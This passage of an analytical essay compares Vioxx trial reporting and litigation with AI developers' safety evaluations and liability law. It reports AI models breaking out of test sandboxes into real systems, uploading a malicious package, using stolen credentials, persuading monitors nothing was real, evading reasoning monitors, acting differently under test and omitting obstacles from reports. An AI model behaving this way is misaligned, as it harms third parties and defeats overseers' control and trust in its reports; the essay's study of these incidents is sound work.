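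Some states acted separately. In May 2008 Merck agreed to pay $58 million to 29 states and the District of Columbia, which had accused it of playing down the drug's risks in its advertising. Louisiana sued to recover what its Medicaid programme had spent on Vioxx, but Judge Fallon, who heard the case without a jury in 2010, ruled for Merck. A state that sues over misleading statements does not have to prove that anyone had a heart attack, but it generally has to show that the statements affected what it paid for. Similarly, a patient has to show that a better warning would have changed the prescription.

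### The Martin Report

In November 2004, long before these cases ended, Merck's board set up a special committee of six outside directors to oversee an inquiry. The committee hired John Martin, a former federal judge at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. With 14 lawyers and six legal assistants, Martin spent 20 months interviewing employees and reviewing documents. Merck published his report on 6 September 2006. It ran to more than 1,700 pages with appendices, and the inquiry cost over $20 million.

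Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006) quotes Martin's conclusion that management "acted with integrity and had legitimate reasons" for its decisions, given what it knew at the time. He found no basis for the accusation that senior officials had knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits. According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006), he accepted that Merck's researchers had been wrong about the cause of the heart attacks but found that they had never tried to hide the risk. He directed most of his criticism at the sales team.

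Critics doubted his independence. In the Los Angeles Times article *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, Jay Gould, a securities lawyer not involved in the litigation, said that the conclusion of a company's own lawyers could not be surprising, because "We're not paid to be impartial." Farsetta wrote on the website PR Watch that Alex Berenson, who covered Vioxx for *The New York Times*, thought the study read "like a defense brief".

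According to Claims Journal (2006), Mark Goodman, a partner on the investigation, said nobody had directly asked the team's members whether they had conflicts of interest with Merck, but their professional ethics would have required them to raise any. Martin expected some cynics to call the work a whitewash and pointed to its bulk as evidence of independence. But a client can pay for a large investigation, so its bulk shows effort rather than independence.

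A more serious weakness is that outsiders could not check Martin's work. Lawyers for Vioxx patients asked for the notes of his interviews, and in March 2007 Judge Fallon refused. American courts protect material that lawyers prepare for possible litigation, and Fallon found that preparing for litigation was the investigation's main purpose. When the committee hired Martin, shareholders had already filed six lawsuits on the company's behalf and federal agencies were investigating.

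The patients' lawyers argued that the real purpose was publicity. Merck had released the findings less than a week before a Vioxx trial began in Fallon's court, and Martin's firm had retained public relations consultants. Fallon accepted that favourable coverage may have been one motive but not that it was the main one. He said the patients' lawyers had access to the same employees and documents, and that Merck was not using Martin's findings in court, though he would reconsider if it tried to.

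The ruling is conventional, but it gave Merck a considerable advantage because the company could present the findings to the public as an independent account while keeping the interviews behind them confidential as preparation for lawsuits. Readers cannot tell whether Martin's team pressed Scolnick about the difference between his e-mails and his public statements, or how he answered.

None of this makes Martin's conclusion wrong. Justice Jessup, who had no ties to Merck, also found that the company had reasoned its way to its view of naproxen and believed it. But Martin was answering a narrow question. William Bowen, who led the special committee, said the board mainly wanted to know whether senior people had "knowingly put people at risk in ways that they should not have done". Under the rule Chesler applied, executives who never did so could still have defrauded investors if they presented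 the naproxen hypothesis with more confidence than they knew their evidence supported.

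## How AI developers report safety evaluations

AI developers who report on their own models face the same choices that arose in VIGOR. They decide when to stop testing, what to compare a model with, which results to publish, how to combine them and how to explain them. Some documented cases closely resemble VIGOR, but several of the clearest concern how capable a model looks rather than how safe it is.

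### From testing to the system card

A developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and tests the promising ones. Some tests measure ability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network. Others measure behaviour, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or misleads the person using it. Released models usually also have safeguards outside the model itself, including classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Testers often switch these safeguards off to find out what the model would do if somebody got past them.

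Outside groups may also test models, usually for a short time. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. It delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The developer then describes the model and its tests in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse), false statements, deception and how easily people can monitor the model. It also includes results from two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

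A system card contains judgements as well as data. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, was "low". Anthropic also chose the tests, ran most of them and decided what "low" means.

### Which version, and up to what date

There does not seem to be a documented case of an AI developer choosing a cut-off date that left known failures out of its safety results. A more common problem is that people may use a different model from the one the testers evaluated.

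Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, SecureBio tested an early variant with its classifiers off. The variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. A report on the early variant alone would have made the released model look worse than it was. If a developer instead loosens a model's refusals after testing, a report on the tested variant would make the released model look safer than it is.

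Outsiders who test a model after release may not know which model produced an answer. Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt sent to Claude Fable 5, and in the company's own apps a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged ones. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry. A tester who missed that entry would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

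The closest parallel to VIGOR's late heart attacks involves Anthropic. On 23 July 2026 the company began searching its test records for cases in which a model had reached the real internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated the same day, repeated the company's assessment that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed "very low alignment risk". In a later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low", citing the incidents.

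The timing was awkward, but none of the incidents involved Opus 5, and Anthropic disclosed them six days later. The VIGOR researchers, by contrast, had months to add the late heart attacks to their paper. A system card is also much easier to correct than a journal article. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several addenda to earlier cards.

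### The previous model as the comparison

Developers mostly compare a new model with its predecessor. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic described the model's child safety and mental health results as comparable to Claude Opus 5's. OpenAI likewise compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Comparing a new model with the previous one is sensible for a customer deciding whether to switch, just as comparing Vioxx with naproxen was for a patient who needed a painkiller. But the comparison does not show whether either model is safe. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 1% of test conversations, and this rate rises by a tenth with each of the next six versions. The developer could fairly describe the result in each version's card as similar to the previous model's, even though the rate would reach almost 1.8% by the sixth.

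The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a related objection to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that GPT-6 Astra had already seemed to him "pretty misaligned". He also expected such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score would mean the developer was losing ground. The second point is a prediction, but the first applies to any safety claim based on a comparison with an earlier model.

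Comparing different companies' models is even harder. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that developers often test different things, and that even when they report the same test, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Each company can therefore choose a comparison that suits it without reporting any false numbers.

### Twenty-seven private variants

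The best-documented case of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and keep the scores they did not like off the public list. Meta tested 27 variants this way in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Google had ten private variants between January and March 2025, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

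Every score is partly luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. A company that publishes only the highest of several scores tends to publish the luckiest. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or teams ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

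The margin of error on the identical copies was about 21 points either way. With that much noise, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and the best of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points too high. (The paper's own simulations are less reliable, since it reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.)

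Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not show how much Meta gained. Several of them worked for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticised, though they disclosed this. Testing many variants is a normal part of development, and a company has good reason to release the best one. The error is to publish the score used to choose that variant as if it were an ordinary measurement. Scoring the chosen variant again with new votes would remove most of the selection bias.

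Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not whether a model is safe. No comparable study appears to show a developer running a safety test on dozens of model variants and publishing only the best result. Doing so would inflate the score in the same way, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because the company chooses what to include in a system card.

Outsiders can see some omissions in developers' safety reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes system cards that mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. A reader of such a card cannot tell what the evaluators checked.

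### One try or sixteen

How researchers combine results can change a conclusion even when they publish everything. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) showed this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question six times.

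They then scored the same answers in several ways. The usual score is the share of individual attempts that are correct. Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times. If a question has *c* correct answers out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen answers are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With five correct answers out of six, the chance is 5/15, or 33%.

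A single wrong answer can therefore lower the strict score sharply. If a model answers three questions in a family correctly every time and gets the fourth wrong once in six tries, its ordinary score for the family is 96% and its strict score is 33%.

| Model | At least one of 16 correct | Single try correct | All 16 correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
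| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on the strict score. Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on single tries and by 29 on the strict score. Part of that gap arose because Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures. If refusals were excluded, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%.

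These results do not mean that developers who report single tries are hiding something. Any test that requires 16 successes in a row will produce lower scores, and the researchers picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Four people also tried the original question in each family, and all four were right in only 86 of the 136 families.

The right way to combine safety test results depends on how the harm would happen. A person looking for dangerous instructions can ask more than once. If a model refuses 98% of such requests and each try is independent, someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The average refusal rate is accurate, but it describes only a single attempt.

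An average across different harms can also hide worse results for one of them, as Merck's combined outcomes could hide a rise in heart attacks. Anthropic avoided this in the Opus 5.5 card by reporting the categories separately. In long conversations, the model had improved on biological weapons but become worse on surveillance and influence operations.

### Two explanations for the break-ins

The strongest parallel with the naproxen hypothesis is Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins. Each break-in happened during a capture-the-flag exercise run by the company, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left the real internet open.

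Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious program to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the program, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic judged the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The company argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation, since they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning.

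Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited what it could see to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model behaved much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now thought that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what the model believed.

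A second reassuring observation also proved unreliable. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that the newest of the three models stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. When researchers replayed that run, the model kept attacking in most of the repeats, so the original result was probably luck.

Like Merck with VIGOR, Anthropic first preferred the explanation more favourable to its product. But Anthropic's July account, unlike Merck's March 2000 news release, included much of the evidence against that explanation. It quoted Mythos 5's early reasoning that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and described the model's persistence as less than ideal.

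Anthropic could also test its explanation within weeks by replaying the events, whereas Merck needed a long trial with a placebo group. An AI developer therefore has less reason to leave a convenient explanation untested. Replays have limits, though, because the model in a replay really is in a simulation.

### Unflattering findings

Anthropic's September assessment is also the best evidence that a developer can report against its own interests. The company acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could have emphasised that the rate had fallen by more than half, but it called both newer models' rates concerning. It also found that one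 set of its monitors would have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake.

The company also added a late event to its count, whereas the VIGOR paper excluded late events. The company's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some records. In August, while gathering material for outside investigators, the company found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

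Anthropic probably could have kept quiet about the intrusions for some time, since the two affected organisations it had reached by July had not noticed them. However, it began searching for intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure may therefore have prompted Anthropic's.

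OpenAI has also published unfavourable findings. Mowshowitz, who doubts that the company's safety measures are adequate, listed several from its GPT-6.2 card. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and they had at first become easier to jailbreak. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had already acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it.

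In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on what caused the threats.

An AI developer that publishes some bad safety results may still have withheld others. The VIGOR article included an unfavourable result, but its readers could not have known what it left out.

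### Standards, preregistration and outside review

Reporting standards are the simplest remedy for selective reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for chemical and biological tests, so that outsiders can judge the results from the developer's report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) measures how completely developers and others report their tests. A similar standard for drug trials would have required the VIGOR paper to give the number of heart attacks.

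*Evaluation Cards* draws only on published results, so it can show when a published test lacks details, but not when a company ran a test and never mentioned it. There is little sign so far that standards have changed what developers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites analyses that found the quality of reporting had declined over time.

Preregistration helps expose unreported tests. Researchers publish their plan before they have any results, so readers can later compare the plan with the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how this can work when models change every few months. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their data, settings, exclusion rules and criteria for choosing future models, and then tested the six eligible models that came out afterwards. They could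 not have tuned their plan to those six models, which had not yet been released.

Testing eleven configurations on 14 models gives 154 combinations, and if there were no real effect, about eight would still appear statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The study shows that preregistration is practical for academic researchers, but not that a developer with a release date to meet would stick to a plan. *Evaluation Cards* describes PREP-Eval, a preregistration system for AI tests, as still to be implemented.

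For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues proposed a similar but simpler rule. The site would permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three.

Outside review has the best evidence behind it. SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and the model went from rarely refusing in the relevant test to always refusing. This evidence is limited because the updated variant was checked with the same test that had exposed the problem, and a developer can fix the behaviour a test measures without fixing similar behaviour elsewhere.

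Reviewers have also disagreed with the companies that gave them access. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. In its March review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. It added that its confidence was based partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of models automating research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

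Both reviews are public, and METR described in an appendix what it was able to see, which makes its work easier to check than the Martin Report on Vioxx. Still, METR depended on Anthropic for access, and companies and reviewers do not always agree on how much to publish. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a Reuters report from that October about a dispute over what independent reviews make public.

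These remedies all depend on tests, but some harms appear only in use. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a system for reporting harmful events after release, modelled partly on the one for medicines. Companies would have to report a narrow class of severe events, and anyone could voluntarily report lesser ones. The paper warns that broader requirements could discourage people from reporting or overwhelm regulators with poor data.

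### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

AI safety evaluations do not produce a relative risk of injury like the ones in the Vioxx lawsuits, because nobody randomly assigns people to live with or without a new AI model the way drug trials like VIGOR assign patients to treatments. Some developers have run experiments in which volunteers attempt a task with or without a model's help, but these measure the volunteers' performance rather than whether anyone is harmed.

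AI developers also have no agreed outcome to measure, comparable to a confirmed heart attack in a drug trial. They often invent their own tests, some of them very small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI on biology tests, one of which uses 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics, so each experiment makes up almost 5% of the test. Medical specialists judged the events in Merck's trials, but in AI evaluations another model often judges the results. Kelly and colleagues used a Google model to mark the answers, then had an Anthropic model check the ones marked wrong, and it rated 3% of those as possibly correct or defensible. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious records of its own models' behaviour.

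AI models change much faster than drugs, which stay the same during a trial and for years afterwards. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in July 2026 and published in November, and 16 of the 18 models they evaluated came out after the questions were finished. A three-year study like APPROVe would end long after the model it tested had become obsolete. However, researchers can repeat an AI test thousands of times in a few days, which no drug company can do with patients.

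The most unusual difference is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A drug trial only has to blind patients and doctors, but an AI developer has to keep the model itself from recognising the test, which becomes harder as models improve.

Evaluation awareness could make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves well only when it detects a test. It could also make a model look more dangerous. In Anthropic's simulated break-ins, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate might overstate what they would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation when it was not.

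## What the Vioxx rulings imply for liability over AI test results

No court seems to have decided a case in which an AI developer found a harmful behaviour in its own tests, played it down, and was then sued by someone the behaviour had hurt. The Vioxx rulings give some idea of where such a claim would be strong and where it would probably fail, although they are not binding in AI cases and sometimes contradict each other.

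Suppose a developer runs 10,000 simulated conversations in which a user mentions a prescribed medicine. Its new model encourages the user to stop taking the medicine in 100 of them (1%). The previous model did so in 20 of 10,000 (0.2%). The relative risk is 5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.1 to 8.1. The developer reports both rates in its system card and says the gap arose because the older model was unusually cautious. Months later, a man with epilepsy discusses his tablets with the new model, stops taking them and is injured in a seizure.

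### What the caution explanation would have to show

The gap could be explained by the older model often declining to discuss medicines at all. To explain a fivefold difference, it must have declined in 80% of the conversations, because 20 harmful answers in the remaining 2,000 is a rate of 1%, the same as the new model's. Similarly, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain a relative risk of 5 in VIGOR. If the older model declined in only 60% of conversations, it gave 20 harmful answers in 4,000, or 0.5%, and the new model's answers are still harmful twice as often.

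The developer can check this by counting refusals in records it already has, so it could hardly argue in court that the cause was uncertain if it had never checked.

The explanation would also help the developer less than the naproxen explanation helped Merck. If naproxen had prevented the heart attacks, Vioxx might have been harmless, but the new model gave dangerous advice in 1% of conversations regardless of how the older one behaved. The developer has also stated in the system card that it once had a safer design. People who sue over a defective design often have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and this user could cite that statement. The developer could answer that the older model was too cautious, since a model that won't discuss medicines is no use to someone worried about a side effect. That is a serious defence, but by making it the developer would concede that it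 gave up some safety for usefulness.

### Whom the developer would have to tell

Federal rules required Merck to warn doctors as soon as there was reasonable evidence of an association between Vioxx and a serious hazard. AI developers have no equivalent rule for ordinary injuries, so an injured user would probably rely on negligence. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm. The user might also bring a product liability claim, but American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed.

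Justice Jessup held that Merck Australia should have told doctors about the VIGOR signal even though nobody knew its cause. By that standard, the developer in the hypothetical should disclose both rates and present the older model's caution as one possible explanation. It did publish the rates, which makes its system card more candid than the VIGOR article.

An AI developer that reports a test result in its system card may not have told the right people. A drug company owes its warning mainly to the prescribing doctor, but a chatbot user has no such intermediary. The developer would therefore owe its warning to the user, and very few users read system cards. The appeal judges in Peterson's case thought that his doctor had other ways to learn of a change to the product information, but an ordinary chatbot user has far fewer.

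If a pharmacy builds the model into its own app, the pharmacy might take the doctor's place in passing on warnings. American courts sometimes let a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to do this, but only if the buyer knows about the danger. A warning does not help bystanders, such as a pedestrian the man hits if he has his seizure while driving.

An AI developer also has options that Merck lacked. It can display a warning in the conversation when somebody mentions a medicine, or it can retrain the model, whereas Merck could not change the rofecoxib molecule. A judge might therefore decide that even a clear warning was inadequate if the developer could have fixed the fault.

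### Whether a warning would have helped

In McDarby's case the jurors had to presume that his doctor would have heeded an adequate warning. With the same presumption, the man with epilepsy would pass this step unless the developer had evidence that he would have ignored a warning. He could easily lose if the judge instead worked out what would probably have happened, as Jessup did, because many people would keep using a chatbot after reading that it gives bad advice about medicines in one test conversation out of 100. He would no doubt testify that he would have stopped, but the judge might discount this because the testimony would come after the seizure.

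The developer may have better evidence than any Vioxx court had of whether a warning would have changed what people did. Technology companies often show different versions of a product to different users and compare their behavior, so a developer could measure how many people ask a pharmacist after seeing a warning. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, a commentary by lawyers at BakerHostetler, expect plaintiffs to show juries results like these alongside internal e-mails. They imagine a company that hides its safety features because showing them reduces use of the product. A developer with a record like that would find it hard to argue that a warning would have made no difference.

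The user could also argue that disclosure would have changed what someone else did. If a prominent warning had led a large customer to complain and the developer to delay the release, it wouldn't matter whether the user would have read the warning.

### How the user could prove causation

The user starts with an advantage over Carol Ernst, who could not show that a clot had killed her husband. He can show what the model told him, provided the developer has kept the conversation. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) that a developer can log what people do with a model on its own servers, but not once it has released the model for anyone to download and run. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a person may never learn that a criminal used AI to steal their bank details.

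Even with the transcript, he has to prove that the model's advice led him to stop taking his tablets and that stopping caused his seizure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that he would have kept taking them without the advice, and that stopping triples the risk of a seizure. By the formula the Texas courts used, stopping the tablets causes two-thirds of the seizures among people who stop. If the two chances are independent, the probability that the advice caused his seizure is 60% of 67%, or 40%, which is less likely than not even though each step is more likely than not. A jury would probably pay more attention to the transcript than to this calculation, but an appeal judge might not.

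The fivefold difference in the tests matters mainly if the user argues that the developer should have kept the older model's caution. That would have avoided about 80% of the harmful answers, so the chance that it would have prevented his seizure is 80% of 40%, or 32%. The careless part of the company's conduct must have caused the injury, a requirement Ramakrishnan calls "tortious-aspect causation". It is especially hard to meet when the carelessness was a lack of testing, because the user would have to show that more tests would have exposed the problem and led the developer to act on it.

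Ramakrishnan doubts that this will defeat many deserving plaintiffs, because judges often relax the rules when the evidence of carelessness is strong. His main example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Under that approach, the man with epilepsy would get his case to a jury, though a court as strict as the one in *Garza* might stop him. Texas and Australian judges were equally free to relax the rules in the Vioxx cases, but they mostly declined to.

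He may also struggle to find an expert witness. According to Ramakrishnan, many of the people who understand these models best used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study the models.

### Disclosure laws in late 2026

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must disclose | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, with no false or misleading statements about such risks | State attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
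| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Reports on each model, with an almost identical rule on statements | State attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | A safety report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Federal law displacing state AI laws | Proposed, not passed | – | – |

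California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to regulating a sentence like the one about the older model's caution. Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which they can do in a system card. No developer of a frontier model may make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", unless the statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exemption while cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

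A developer must meet both requirements of the exemption, sincerity and reasonableness. On Jessup's view of the evidence, Merck sincerely believed the naproxen hypothesis, but it would also have had to show that it was reasonable to remove the word "unclear" from its March 2000 press release.

This rule would not help the man with epilepsy, because his injury did not involve catastrophic risk. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the New York definition, which California's closely resembles. To meet it, a model must pose a risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident and in one of a few listed ways. Advice that injures thousands of people one at a time doesn't qualify. Vioxx, which led to a $4.85 billion settlement, would also have fallen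 outside such a definition, because its users' heart attacks were separate incidents.

In the text published by the New York State Senate, the RAISE Act's ban on misleading statements has the same exemption as California's. Section 1427 of New York's General Business Law gives injured people no right to sue under the act, and California also leaves enforcement to its attorney general. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a team dedicated to enforcing the act.

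The laws can also fail to cover serious events. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face. Legislators had limited some types of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thinks narrowing the coverage was a mistake.

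Illinois has passed a similar law, but Congress could displace all three. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do so quickly (McDaniel, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Merck's preemption defence failed because federal law allowed it to strengthen its own warning. A developer would have a better argument if Congress expressly barred state rules, though the wording would determine whether the bar covered ordinary negligence claims.

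The EU's AI Act has extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has the capabilities to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can follow the code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they tell the AI Office how they evaluated a model and why they consider its risks acceptable, but they do not have to publish the whole report. The Commission's power to fine them began in August 2026.

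The code does not provide for compensation, but a separate EU directive on product liability does. The directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and lets judges presume a defect if a company fails to hand over relevant evidence. It keeps a state-of-the-art defence like the one that protected Merck Australia. That defence would be weak in the hypothetical because the developer's tests had already revealed the harmful advice, and only the reason for the gap between the two models was uncertain.

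### Lawsuits over known dangers and shortened testing

Several people have already sued OpenAI over what it allegedly knew or failed to test. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, sued in August 2025. They allege that the chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and that OpenAI then "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week" (complaint, quoted in Ramakrishnan). They also allege that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. In another case, First County Bank alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short.

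OpenAI denied the Raines' account that November. It said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and the model had passed, "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". It also alleged that Adam Raine had a pre-existing mental illness. Merck made similar arguments about Vioxx patients' diseased arteries. Because OpenAI relies on the scorecard, the family has good reason to ask for the tests behind it, including any that OpenAI did not publish.

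State governments have brought broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts advertisements presenting ChatGPT as safe and reliable with evidence of its errors and alleged role in suicides and shootings. The claims include negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and breaches of a consumer protection law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

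California's suit is closer to a dispute over test results. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that they had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its models more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

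These are allegations, and OpenAI may have good answers. On the first page of the complaint, Bonta cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. Like the investors who sued Merck, he can argue about what the company said and knew without proving that it injured any particular person.

### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Private companies can also commit securities fraud when they sell shares, but a public listing makes it easier in two ways to bring a claim over safety statements.

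The company's prospectus is subject to section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Investors who bought shares in the offering don't have to prove scienter, which Merck's investors spent years trying to establish. If the prospectus contained a false or misleading statement about something important, the company is liable even if it was careful. *Omnicare*, the ruling that a sincere opinion can mislead, was a section 11 case, so it applies directly. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical wrote in a prospectus that it believed the older model's caution explained the gap, although its count of refusals showed that caution explained only part of it. That opinion would not "fairly align" with the information the developer held, even if its executives believed it.

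Investors who sue over a system card or press release issued after the offering once again have to prove scienter under section 10(b). But once shares trade in a large public market, American courts usually presume that investors relied on the market price, and therefore on public statements that affected it. Without that presumption, each investor would have to prove reliance on the statement, which would make a class action almost impossible.

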